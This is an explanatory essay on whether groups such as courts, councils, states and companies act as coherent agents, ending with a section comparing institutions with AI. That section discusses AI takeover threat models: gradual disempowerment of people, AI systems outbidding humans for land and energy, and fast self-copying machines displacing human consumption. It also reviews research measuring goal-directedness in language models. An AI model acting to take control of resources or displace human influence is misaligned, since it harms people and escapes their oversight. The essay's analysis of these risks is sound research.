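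The court could instead take the questions in a fixed order and let earlier answers settle later ones, but then whoever sets the order can decide the case. If the court votes first on the contract and the breach, the defendant is liable. If it votes first on liability and then on the contract, the defendant is not liable, and the court must conclude that there was no breach, although two judges think there was.

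Letting one judge decide removes the contradiction, but it leaves the other judges with no say. An observer could then predict the court's judgments by studying that judge alone.

A group that requires a large enough supermajority never accepts a contradiction of this kind. Suppose nine judges accept a statement only if at least seven of them do. Accepting three conflicting statements would take at least 21 votes, but a consistent judge can accept at most two of the three, so the nine judges can cast at most 18. However, the group may then have no view on many questions. When five judges favour liability and four oppose it, the court accepts neither side, even though the parties need a verdict.

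Kornhauser and Sager propose that judges who face the paradox should discuss which method suits the case and then choose one by a "metavote". But judges might choose whichever method gives the verdict they already favour. In the contract case, Judges 2 and 3 could use the metavote to have the court vote on the verdict.

### Whether consistency gives a group a mind of its own

A court that votes on premises can hold a defendant liable even when most of its judges individually would not, so its judgment is not a summary of theirs. Members who want their group to achieve its goals need it to stay consistent, even if this means overriding their own majority view, as in Pettit's example of the political party. List and Pettit conclude that a group that reliably stays consistent in this way has a mind of its own.

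*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) quotes the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held the opposing view that attributing a belief to a group is always an indirect way of attributing it to its members. If this means that a group believes whatever most of its members believe, the court is a good counterexample. But Quinton could answer that the court's verdict indirectly reports what the judges believe about the contract and the breach, since those beliefs and the voting rule completely determine the verdict. Roth raises the related worry that if a group's attitudes reduce to its members' attitudes in some such way, treating the group as an additional thinker counts the same attitudes twice.

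When a group's verdict departs from the view of its majority, that is also weak evidence that the group has a mind. A spreadsheet could produce the same result by combining the votes on the premises, and a court that tossed a coin would often overrule its majority too. It would be better evidence if the court later built on a judgment that most of its members had rejected, for example by following it as a precedent.

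Townsend questions whether the majority's contradiction is a failure of reasoning. Suppose a television station asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace one of two programmes. Most want the diving, but most don't want to drop the first programme and most don't want to drop the second. No viewer holds contradictory views, because a different pair makes up each majority. Calling the viewers collectively irrational assumes that they are a single thinker.

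Pettit can reply that the viewers have no common purpose, while the judges must jointly award or refuse damages. Townsend concedes that the contradiction would become the viewers' problem if they bought the station. A common purpose explains why the judges need the court to be consistent, but it doesn't show that the court is an agent in its own right, since the judges might serve that purpose by coordinating as individuals.

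### How often voters produce a cycle

If three voters rank three options at random, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6 per cent. It approaches 9 per cent as the number of voters grows, and is higher with more options.

Real electorates produce far fewer cycles. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which more than 400,000 people rated parties or candidates, and converted the ratings into rankings. Only Peru's 2011 presidential election appeared to lack a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote. The cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Of the 8,099 possible sets of three parties or candidates, only five had cyclic majorities.

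They attribute this mainly to ideology. If all voters place the parties on the same left-right line and prefer those closer to themselves, no cycle can arise. The simulated countries that voted on pollution avoided cycles for a similar reason, since they were choosing a single quantity. Real voters don't fit this pattern perfectly, but they come close enough. In the Dutch election of 2017, the liberal party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 15 respondents, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by only 8. Even so, a cycle would have needed about 16 more respondents who ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, and only 50 of the 938 respondents held that ranking.

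Surveys may not capture how people would rank the parties on a ballot, but actual ballots give similar results. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) examined large sets of elections in which voters ranked the options.

| Ranked ballots | Number of votes held | Votes without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australia | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 |

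One of the American cases was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Voters preferred Mike Hutchinson to Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick to Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo to Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson won because the count eliminated Manigo first. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) found a similar cycle in a poll about whom Danish voters wanted as prime minister.

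About 26 per cent of the online polls had no Condorcet winner, but some of these were probably ties, which are common in small groups. In the polls that did have a winner, an average of 33 people chose among nine options. Company boards and ministerial committees are more like these groups than a national electorate, so the low rate of cycles in elections may not apply to them.

### Cycles in legislatures

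Legislators often vote on a bill in stages, which could hide a cycle. The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that cycles had repeatedly affected American politics. One of his cases was a 1956 bill in the House of Representatives to help pay for school buildings. The House adopted Adam Clayton Powell's amendment to deny the money to segregated schools, then rejected the amended bill. If a majority also preferred the original bill to no bill, as Riker argued, the House's preferences formed a cycle.

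But the House never voted between the original bill and no bill, so Riker had to infer which it preferred. Members who opposed all federal aid to schools also had a reason to support the amendment, because it would turn Southern members against the bill. Their votes may not show which version they preferred.

Gerry Mackie examined Riker's cases and other published examples of cycles in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and concluded that almost all of them were mistaken. This strongly challenges the claim that cycles are common in legislatures. It is weaker evidence that they are rare, because missing votes make a cycle hard to rule out as well as hard to prove.

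### Courts where the method of voting mattered

The doctrinal paradox is easier to document, because judges publish their reasons. According to Cohen, in *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox*, scholars had found roughly twenty examples in the history of the US Supreme Court, which votes on outcomes, not on issues. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), a former coal company challenged a law that made it pay for retired miners' health care. Four justices thought that the law took the company's property unconstitutionally, one thought that it violated due process, and four thought that it did neither. The company won by five votes to four, although five justices rejected its argument about property and eight rejected its argument about due process. (Four of the eight did not formally rule on due process, but they made their view clear.)

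Cohen adds eleven cases in which the justices disagreed about an earlier decision. In *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation* (2007), taxpayers wanted to challenge government spending that they said supported religion. Seven justices accepted an earlier ruling that favoured such challenges, and six thought it applied to this case. But only four accepted both points, so the taxpayers lost. Cohen argues that voting issue by issue would not remove the paradox, because a single issue can split into whether a precedent is right and whether it applies.

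About thirty cases is a small number for a court with more than two centuries of decisions. Friedman and Weymark looked for further disputes over precedent between 2010 and 2018. They found 19 decisions in which no opinion had majority support, but only one plausible example of the paradox, and whether it counts depends on how one reads Justice Scalia's opinion. However, some cases don't show up in the records, because a judge who thinks there was no contract has no need to say whether there was a breach.

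Supreme Court justices sometimes vote against their own reasoning so that the Court can reach a decision. *A Tale of Two Vote Switches* describes *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), about whether the government had properly appointed its patent judges. Five justices said it had not, but they disagreed about the remedy. Four wanted a senior official to review the patent judges' decision, and one wanted to set the decision aside. The other four justices saw no violation to remedy. Three of them still voted for the review, which gave it seven votes. Without their switch, no outcome would have had a majority.

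### Whether groups are less consistent than people

Individuals also fail tests of coherence. For *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky offered students gambles in which the chance of winning rose slightly as the prize fell. Several students chose the larger prize when two gambles were similar but the better chance of winning when choosing between the two most different gambles, so their preferences formed a cycle. Tversky had selected students who seemed likely to do this, so the study shows that such cycles happen but doesn't measure how common they are.

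Talking in a group can make people more coherent when a question has a demonstrably correct answer. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin tested this in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* (2010). They told participants about Linda, an outspoken former student activist, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When a correct answer earned money, about a third of the people who answered alone got it wrong, compared with about a tenth of those who could first consult two others.

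Discussion seems to help less when nobody can prove an answer right. In *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?* (1999), John Bone, John Hey and John Suckling studied choices between lotteries. Many people prefer a sure $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $45, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $45 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. The second pair is the first with every chance divided by four, so under standard theory the preference should not change. Bone and colleagues found that pairs of people were no more consistent than individuals on problems of this kind.

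In the first experiment, each person gave an individual answer after the discussion, and in the second, each pair had to agree on a choice. Neither involved a vote, so the results don't show how consistent a group is when it combines its members' views by voting, which is where the two paradoxes arise.

### What a contradiction shows about agency

A single cycle does not disqualify a group as an agent, because Tversky's students also chose in cycles and we still count them as agents. As with Varian's measure of lost profit, the size of the loss is more informative than the fact that a failure occurred. A council that contradicts itself once about the colour of a bench has lost very little. If it keeps trading good land for bad, it is hard to describe as an agent that wants good land.

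Coherence alone is poor evidence of agency. A committee that rejects every proposal never contradicts itself, and one that obeys its chair is as coherent as the chair. A group can also be predictable without being coherent. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) argue in *Unpacking the Court* that a court will act consistently from case to case if each of its judges does, but that the body of law it produces may still be incoherent even if each judge is coherent.

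A group's response after someone points out a contradiction is more revealing. The three justices in *Arthrex* gave up the outcome their own reasoning supported because the Court needed to decide. If the town's councillors realize that they have exchanged C for D, they might buy C back and require the developer to present all future offers together. That would be evidence that the council as a body pursues good land and corrects its mistakes. If the council accepts the next bad swap just as readily, the three councillors' rankings and the developer's list of offers will predict its decisions better than any goal attributed to the council itself.

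## Whether a state acts as a single decision-maker

Even a council of three can contradict itself over a few plots of land, and a modern state divides its decisions among many large departments. People still talk about foreign policy as if each state were a unitary actor, with a single mind. Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis is the best-known challenge to this habit. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade.

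### Three explanations of one blockade

Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, imagines someone who watches a game of chess on a screen and cannot see who moves the pieces. The observer would naturally assume that one player is trying to win. But if a rook, a bishop and their pawns keep repeating the same attack, the pieces may belong to separate organizations that follow routines. If a rook moves so that its own side loses a knight and gains nothing except a better position for the rook, several players may be bargaining over the moves.

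Allison then explains the blockade in each of these ways.

| Model | How the state acts | What it explains about the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Rational state | One decision-maker picks the option that best serves the nation's goals | Why the United States acted forcefully but stopped short of an attack |
| Organizational routine | Departments carry out procedures they already have | Why Washington found the missiles when it did, and why a small air strike seemed impossible |
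| Bargaining among officials | Officials with different aims and unequal power push for different outcomes | Why a president who first wanted an air strike chose a blockade |

On the rational account, the United States compared six options. Doing nothing or negotiating would have given the Soviet Union time to make the missiles operational, and secretly approaching Fidel Castro would have been pointless because Soviet troops controlled the missiles. An invasion would have meant fighting 20,000 Soviet soldiers. An air strike would have killed Russians and might have provoked an attack on Berlin. The blockade showed resolve, left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and took place in waters where the US Navy was far stronger.

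Routines explain details that this account leaves out. On 4 October officials decided to send a spy plane over western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles came ten days later, partly because the CIA and the Air Force were arguing about whose pilots should fly. When the president's advisers asked about a strike on the missile sites alone, Air Force planners classed the missiles as "mobile" and prepared a much larger attack of up to 500 sorties. Civilian experts later worked out that moving the missiles would take six days, which made a limited strike a real option, but by then President Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

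Kennedy had at first wanted the air strike. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, opposed it, as did the president's brother Robert and the presidential aide Theodore Sorensen. Kennedy trusted these three more than he trusted the people who favoured a strike. Allison thinks that if the crisis had come in April 1961, before Robert Kennedy and Sorensen took part in such decisions, the United States would probably have bombed Cuba.

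The three accounts are partly compatible. A single rational decision-maker who believed a limited strike would fail might well have chosen the blockade, and the routines explain why that belief was wrong.

Allison also adopts the saying that where officials stand depends on where they sit, meaning that their jobs shape their opinions. The missile crisis is mixed evidence for this. The military chiefs wanted to attack, as their jobs would suggest, but the head of the Defense Department led the opposition, and Allison lists Dean Rusk, the country's chief diplomat, among the supporters of an air strike. Krasner, in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, objects more generally to portraying presidents as controlled by their own bureaucracy, since a president appoints most of the important officials and sets the rules.

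### Whether the rational model had a fair chance

Bendor and Hammond argue that Allison's rational state is so simple that nobody should have expected it to explain much. It makes one choice at one moment, faces no uncertainty and seems to have a single goal. For example, Allison doubts that the Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba mainly to defend it, because other measures would have defended it better. But a state that also wanted to improve the nuclear balance might send missiles even if they were not the best way to defend Cuba.

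Allison's formal statement of the model also leaves out how the other side will react. Bendor and Hammond show why this matters with a small game in which the United States chooses between close and casual inspection of Cuba. If the Soviet Union sends missiles, close inspection is worth 1 to the United States and casual inspection is worth −1. If it sends none, close inspection wastes effort and is worth −1, while casual inspection is worth 2. The Soviet Union wants to send missiles only if inspection is casual.

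No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side would always want to change its choice. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, with the right probabilities. The Soviet Union must send missiles with a probability *p* that makes the two kinds of inspection equally good for the United States:

p − (1 − p) = −p + 2(1 − p), so p = 0.6.

In this game, two perfectly rational states can't reliably predict each other's moves, so either can be surprised. The fact that the United States was surprised in 1962 is therefore evidence against the view that it acted as a fully informed single decision-maker, but not against the view that it acted as a rational one.

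A richer rational model fits more facts, but it brings back the triviality problem. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that nobody has to accept an organizational explanation for an outcome, however badly the outcome suits a goal. The model needs to make predictions based on what the state knew beforehand.

Allison gives a good example from Pearl Harbor. By 7 December 1941 the commander of the US Pacific Fleet had received a war warning and reports that Japanese embassies were destroying their codes. A competent single decision-maker with this information would have sent the fleet to sea, flown air patrols, staffed the warning centre and alerted the Army. The Navy did none of this and instead did what it had done the day before, so predicting no change would have been more accurate than predicting what a competent single decision-maker would do. But Allison chose the case knowing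 how it ended, and a fair comparison would also include the many warnings that armed forces have heeded.

### The defence of the unitary actor

For some questions, who governs a state hardly seems to matter. If each of two states could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack, neither gains by striking first, so an analyst who knows nothing about their leaders can predict that both will hold back. Realists, who explain foreign policy mainly by the distribution of power, extend this reasoning to argue that the danger of a world without a common government pushes states to behave as single actors, whoever runs them.

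In *How States Think* (2023), the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue that most states act rationally most of the time, a claim that Roberts (2023), a historian who reviewed the book favourably, considers common sense. They call a policy rational if leaders base it on a credible theory of how the world works and reach it through genuine deliberation. A disastrous policy can still be rational, because the standard concerns how leaders decide, not how the policy turns out. According to the New York Journal of Books, Mearsheimer and Rosato judge Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 more rational than the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

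The book's argument depends heavily on which theories count as credible. It rejects the theory that force can spread democracy, but a reviewer for The American Conservative could find no clear standard for such judgments other than the two writers' own opinions. Kertzer raises the same problem in *How Political Psychologists Think* (2024) and adds that the book's claims go further than its evidence. Kertzer also thinks the book misreads psychologists, who often revise one assumption about how people choose without concluding that people are irrational.

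In a 2023 exchange with Keren Yarhi-Milo in *Foreign Affairs*, Mearsheimer and Rosato complained that her critical review offered no definition of rationality of its own. They responded to their critics again in *Homo Theoreticus* (2024).

The dispute is mostly about the word "rational", and it doesn't settle whether a state is unitary. A state whose dictator decides everything alone, based on a foolish theory, is unitary but irrational. A cabinet may deliberate well and still reach a compromise that reflects no single set of preferences. Only comparing forecasts can show whether treating the cabinet as one person is useful.

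### Forecasting from factions

In 1968, Allison tried to compare the rational and bargaining models by asking when North Vietnam would surrender. The rational model predicts surrender once the losses from fighting exceed the gains, so bombing should bring it sooner. Allison had examined five earlier surrenders and found that none came at that point. The bargaining model predicts surrender after a change in who held power in Hanoi. North Vietnam never surrendered, so neither prediction about the timing could be tested.

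The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has since built a business on forecasting decisions by modeling the factions involved. His models begin with a list of the people or groups who can affect a decision. Experts estimate what outcome each one wants, how much influence it has and how much it cares about the issue.

Suppose a government is deciding how much to raise military spending.

| Faction | Rise it wants | Influence | Attention to the issue | Weight |
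|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 0% | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| President | 4% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Defence ministry | 10% | 60 | 90% | 54 |

In the simplest version, each faction puts its weight behind whichever of two proposals is closer to what it wants. A rise of 4 per cent beats 10 per cent by 90 to 54 and zero by 104 to 40, so the forecast is 4 per cent. If a scandal then cuts the president's attention to 5 per cent, the president's weight falls to 5. A rise of 10 per cent now beats both 4 per cent and zero by 54 to 45, so the forecast becomes 10 per cent. To an outsider, the state seems to have changed its mind about defence, although no faction wants anything different. The full models also predict which factions will challenge each other and which will give way.

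Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst quoted by the Hoover Institution, says that the agency tested the model on scores of issues before the events happened and found it right 90 per cent of the time. Feder's earlier account, *Factions and Policon*, reports that the CIA's ordinary analysts were also right about 90 per cent of the time, though the model was more precise and predicted the exact outcome about twice as often. The analysts also supplied the model's inputs, so its accuracy depended partly on them.

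*The New Nostradamus* describes a separate evaluation of 21 European Community decisions, which put the probability that the predicted outcome occurred at 97 per cent. The figure can't be the share of predictions that were correct, because 20 out of 21 would be 95 per cent.

Bueno de Mesquita sells forecasts, and Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneers Game* lists large companies and US government agencies among his admirers. He has an interest in his forecasts being judged accurate, and outsiders cannot check the ones that clients keep secret. In *Judging Judgment* (2010), he accepts that peer-reviewed comparisons are the best way to evaluate forecasting tools.

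Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, found that a new version of his model beat its rivals in most tests on European Union decisions. However, one critical variable had the same value in all but nine cases, so the data provided little evidence of what it contributed. An earlier comparison by other researchers, *The European Union Decides* (2006), found that a simple average of the parties' positions, weighted by power and interest, did at least as well as elaborate models of bargaining.

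These tests also don't show that modeling a state as competing factions predicts its behavior better than modeling it as a single actor. The European data divide the Union into its member governments and institutions, but treat each government as one actor.

### Who was in the room

Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, come closer to testing the assumption itself. They collected records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and used biographical details to estimate the hawkishness, or tendency to favour force, of 1,134 participants. If the state responds to its situation as a single actor would, the mix of people at a meeting should make no difference. Nor should the advisers' views matter if only the president's count.

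The meetings produced 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were hostile, ranging from threats to the use of force, and 248 were cooperative. Hostile decisions were more likely the more hawks dominated the discussion, even when Jost and colleagues compared meetings under the same president. The advisers took a real part in the discussion, since participants disagreed in 64 per cent of a sample of meetings. Advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely to recommend hostile policies than those at the 20th.

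This is good evidence that the composition of the group matters, but weaker evidence about cause. A president already leaning towards war may invite more generals. Comparing meetings under one president removes differences between presidents, but not between the problems that president faced. The records also cover only one country. Kertzer's *Advisers in Foreign Policy* (2026) draws on nearly 700,000 pages of documents from the same four decades, which will add detail but no evidence about other countries.

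### What a state pays to save a year of life

Domestic policy allows a more direct test of coherence. If a state's only goal were to save as many years of life as possible on a given budget, it would not pay $5 million to save a year of life in one programme when it could save one for $50,000 in another.

In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected published estimates of the cost per year of life saved for 587 American measures. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

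Suppose a state spends $100 million on road barriers, which save a year of life for every $50,000, and $100 million on controlling a chemical, which saves a year of life for every $5 million. The barriers save 2,000 years of life and the chemical controls save 20. If the state moves half the chemical budget to barriers, the barriers save 3,000 years and the controls save 10. The total rises from 2,020 to 3,010 without any extra spending, provided there are enough dangerous roads left for new barriers to work as well as the old ones.

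In a follow-up study of 185 measures, Tengs and John Graham calculated that the country was spending $21.4 billion a year on them and saving about 57,000 lives. They estimated that allocating the same money better could save about 60,000 more. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objected that most of the environmental measures in that study had never taken effect, so they were poor evidence of what the state was doing. The estimates also left out benefits such as avoided illness and cleaner rivers. Tengs and colleagues discounted future years of life by 5 per cent annually, so a year saved two decades from now counted for little more than a third of a year saved today. This lowers the estimated benefit of measures against cancer, which often develops slowly.

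Moving the money is also harder than the example suggests. Companies pay for most pollution controls themselves, so the money they save when a rule is relaxed does not go into the budget for roads. Some laws also forbid the comparison. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may not consider cost when it sets national air quality standards.

A state could act as a single decision-maker and still have goals besides saving years of life. Its citizens may think it fair to spend more on protecting people from a factory's poison than on protecting drivers from their own mistakes. This could explain part of the gap in cost per year of life saved between controlling toxic substances and preventing injuries. But Tengs and colleagues also found enormous variation within each type of measure, which fairness explains less easily. Inventing a new kind of fairness for every expensive rule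 would make the explanation trivial, because it could then fit any pattern of spending.

Agencies have partly corrected the inconsistency. By the early 2020s, the EPA and the departments of transportation and health used similar values, roughly $10 million to $14 million for each death prevented. A body that cared about coherence would use a common value, which makes contradictions easier to see even though it doesn't make every programme equally cost-effective.

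The practice has since weakened. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for every new one, and limited the total cost of new rules regardless of their benefits. The same order withdrew 2023 guidance that had generally discounted future benefits by 2 per cent a year, and restored a 2003 version that uses 3 and 7 per cent. A benefit 30 years away keeps 55 per cent of its value at a rate of 2 per cent, and 13 per cent at a rate of 7 per cent. In its January 2026 analysis of a rule for gas turbines, the EPA still counted the industry's costs in dollars but stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, saying the estimates were too uncertain.

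A forecaster in 2024 would have learned more about these changes by asking who would win the election than by studying what "the United States" had been willing to pay for a year of life, even though one could describe the changes as a single agent acquiring new preferences.

### When it helps to treat a state as one agent

The unitary model works best for broad forecasts of how a state will respond to a danger to the whole country, when a few leaders control the response. Allison accepts that, under any of his models, the missiles in Cuba made a strong American reaction likely. An analyst could have predicted such a reaction from American interests and military strength, but predicting a blockade instead of an air strike required knowing who was advising Kennedy and what the Air Force had told them.

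Whether a state acts like a single decision-maker also depends on the timescale. Over a few hours, soldiers and officials mostly do what their procedures prescribe, as the Navy did at Pearl Harbor. Over days or weeks, leaders can override some procedures, and the mix of advisers affects what they decide. Over years, the unitary model becomes useful again for aims that almost any government would share, such as avoiding a nuclear war or keeping the country's credit good, but it is much less useful for aims that change at elections.

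Even in foreign policy, a government can make serious mistakes if it treats every message from another state as the considered view of a single decision-maker. In *Lost in Transmission*, Casler and Jost (2025) use India's negotiations with China in 1962 and with Pakistan in 1965 to show how a state's bureaucracy can garble the signals the state sends.

In domestic regulation, the single agency is usually a better unit of analysis than the state. A central bank with a legal inflation target can behave much like one decision-maker, and so can a transport department that assigns the same value to preventing each road death. To predict how much the state will spend to save a life, an analyst should start with which agency is in charge and what the law allows it to consider.

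## What the results imply for comparing institutions with AI

Some writers argue that people have already built powerful artificial agents and partly lost control of them, because companies and states are such agents. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the science fiction writer Charles Stross (2018) calls companies very old, very slow AIs whose employees are as replaceable as the cells of a body. Whatever a company makes, it has to bring in revenue, or it will go bust or a rival will take it over. Stross therefore likens companies to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that would turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Laws restrain companies, but companies can capture their regulators, and the law is often slow. Uber had operated for about eight years before the EU's highest court ruled that it was a taxi service.

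In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang (2017), starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technology companies already behave like this. Most adults can step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. Chiang calls this ability insight, and argues that companies lack it because capitalism does not reward managers for using theirs.

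In *The Handover*, the political theorist David Runciman (2023) follows the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who described the state in 1651 as an artificial man. Runciman argues that states and companies have a superhuman power to act but no superhuman intelligence. They keep working whoever fills their posts, so the same form could spread to countries as different as Denmark and South Korea.

### Five premises

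The comparison with a dangerous AI combines several claims, and only some of them require the institution to be a coherent agent.

| Premise | Does it need a coherent agent? |
|---|---|
| The institution has a goal of its own | It needs an agent, but the agent may be inconsistent |
| It pursues the goal coherently | Yes |
| It resists correction | Partly. An optimizing system can return to its target after a disturbance, but only an agent can foresee a new law and lobby against it |
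| It exceeds human ability | No. A market can find a price that none of its traders could have worked out |
| It harms people as a result | No. Noisy generators keep the neighbours awake even if nobody wants them to |

Apple's search for a new tax home supports the first premise for at least one company, and Volkswagen's defence of its emissions software supports the third. The claim that institutions pursue goals coherently has much less support. For example, most American firms eligible for a tax refund did not claim it.

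Stross accepts that real companies have several agendas, including their official purpose, profit, expansion and the wishes of whoever runs them. This makes them less like a paperclip maximizer, which is frightening because it would give up everything else for paperclips. Starbucks, by contrast, volunteered to pay tax when customers threatened a boycott.

Stross's example of harm is the car, which kills about one and a quarter million people a year. Stross says that the car industry alone isn't a pure maximizer and has to be considered together with oil, road building and insurance. But these industries could cause the deaths as a side effect without acting together as an agent, and Stross gives no evidence that they do. Governments have also made cars much safer by requiring features like seat belts, so the system is at least partly correctable.

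### What companies can do that people cannot

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, based on speed, on numbers and on quality of thought. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, concludes that companies come close only to the kind based on numbers. A company can design every part of a smartphone by dividing the work among many people. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

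Strategy is also hard to divide up. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, beat a team of thousands who voted on each move over the internet. Even a group that always picks its members' best idea gains less and less as it grows. Suppose people's ideas score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 15. The best of ten people's ideas will average about 123, the best of a hundred 138, and the best of a thousand 149. Real groups will usually do worse, because their members think alike and may not recognize the best idea. One Texas power company could have come close to perfect bidding by using a simple rule and public data, but its managers didn't.

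It doesn't matter to Runciman's argument that companies and states are poor strategists. Hobbes believed that groups tend to be stupider than their members, and designed a state that would work even if a fool ran it. Because a state has an army, it can do enormous damage with only ordinary human judgment.

A stronger objection is that institutions are made up of people with their own interests. A manager who commits a crime for a company may go to prison, while the shareholders get most of the gain. No employee would help a company do something that would kill everyone, including themselves. Rivals and governments can also stop the company, because their people think as fast as its employees do.

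These restraints sometimes fail. Volkswagen's engineers wrote illegal software despite the risk to themselves, and competition can push a company towards harm if the dirtier method is cheaper. The restraints should work best against a harm that is sudden and obvious and would affect the staff too.

### Pursuing a goal without maximizing it

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that a system can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. An ordinary thermostat keeps a room near 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A cleverer one might also open the windows. Something close to a true maximizer would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to control the room's temperature. Grace calls systems that push towards a goal without maximizing it "pseudo-agents", and counts people among them. An AI that tries to make Walmart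 profitable might plan and forecast as a good manager would, without ever trying to manipulate everybody's brain.

Judging by the tests, real companies are pseudo-agents too. American retail chains, for example, seem to choose their general price level with profit in mind, but then charge nearly the same in every store. Most of the firms economists have studied are therefore not like single-minded maximizers.

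This is only partly reassuring, because Grace thinks that humans are probably not far along the spectrum from thermostat to maximizer but are already enough like maximizers to be alarming. Her argument is also primarily about AI. If future AI systems turn out to be pseudo-agents, they will resemble companies more closely than the paperclip maximizer does, which will make Stross's comparison more accurate but less frightening.

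Comparing institutions with AI can't settle how dangerous AI is. Chiang suggests that fears of superintelligent AI are genuine but reflect technologists' attitudes, not necessarily a real threat. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) agrees that companies and future AIs are both optimizers unlike people. For example, Facebook's staff know that people enjoy meeting their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. But the post argues that AI's likeness to companies doesn't make the fears absurd, just as the likeness of fusion power plants to stars doesn't mean the plants will never exist.

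Some of the blog's readers answered that Chiang was writing about capitalism, not AI. Most of the essay is about capitalism, but it also draws the reassuring conclusion about AI, which doesn't follow. The fact that laws have mostly kept companies in check doesn't show that AI will be manageable either, because, as Stross notes, AI may change too fast for the law to keep up.

### The argument from dependence

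Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could deprive people of influence without any sudden takeover. They give two reasons why economies and states serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and economies and states need people to function. About 60 per cent of America's output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of that output, so firms have to pay people and sell them things they want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and let them take part in politics.

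If AI did most of the work, people would lose influence both as workers and as voters. A strike has no force if the employer can replace the strikers with software. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to please its voters.

This part of the argument doesn't require a market to have a goal. The market with six traders still worked after the trader who valued a good most lost their job, but it served people with more money. Kulveit and colleagues fear that something similar could happen to most of humanity. In their milder scenario, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments while AI systems direct a growing share of the economy. In the worse scenario, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

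*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes an extreme case, modeled by Ely and Szentes. In the model, machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves, and some copy themselves faster than others. If the market can't reliably identify the fast copiers, they take over in every stable outcome, and human consumption falls to zero. The process works like natural selection, so nobody has to intend the result. But it depends on the machines remaining hard to tell apart, and their owners would have a strong incentive to learn to distinguish them.

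The disempowerment argument therefore still holds given the finding that markets can optimize without being agents. Its claim that the loss of human influence would be permanent depends more on companies being agents. People who saw their influence shrinking could try to tax or restrict AI. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and so become richer still. To do this, companies would have to act deliberately for their own benefit, as those that opposed the global minimum tax did, but they would not have to be single-minded maximizers.

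It is harder to test whether institutions serve people because they need those people. As Kulveit and colleagues say, nobody has seen an economy that didn't depend on human work. States support pensioners, who no longer work, but pensioners still vote, so they are only a partial counterexample. States funded largely by oil would be a better comparison because they need less tax from their citizens, though they still need soldiers and officials.

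*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people slowly lose influence. But if millions of people lost their jobs within a few years, they might riot or elect a government that halted the process. A gradual scenario needs some reason why they would do neither.

### Testing AI systems for goals

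Researchers have begun to apply similar tests to AI. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate a model's pursuit of a goal from its ability. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − result of random choices) / (best result possible with the model's abilities − result of random choices).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five blocks. Its measurements of the blocks are inaccurate, so it should measure each one several times. Two blocks picked at random give a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the best two of five give 17.5. Suppose that when a model's only task is to measure the blocks, it does so well enough for towers averaging 17 centimetres. If the towers it builds average 16.5, it has gained 1.5 of the 2 centimetres its measuring allows over random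 picking, so it scores 0.75. If they average 17, it scores 1, even though they aren't the tallest possible.

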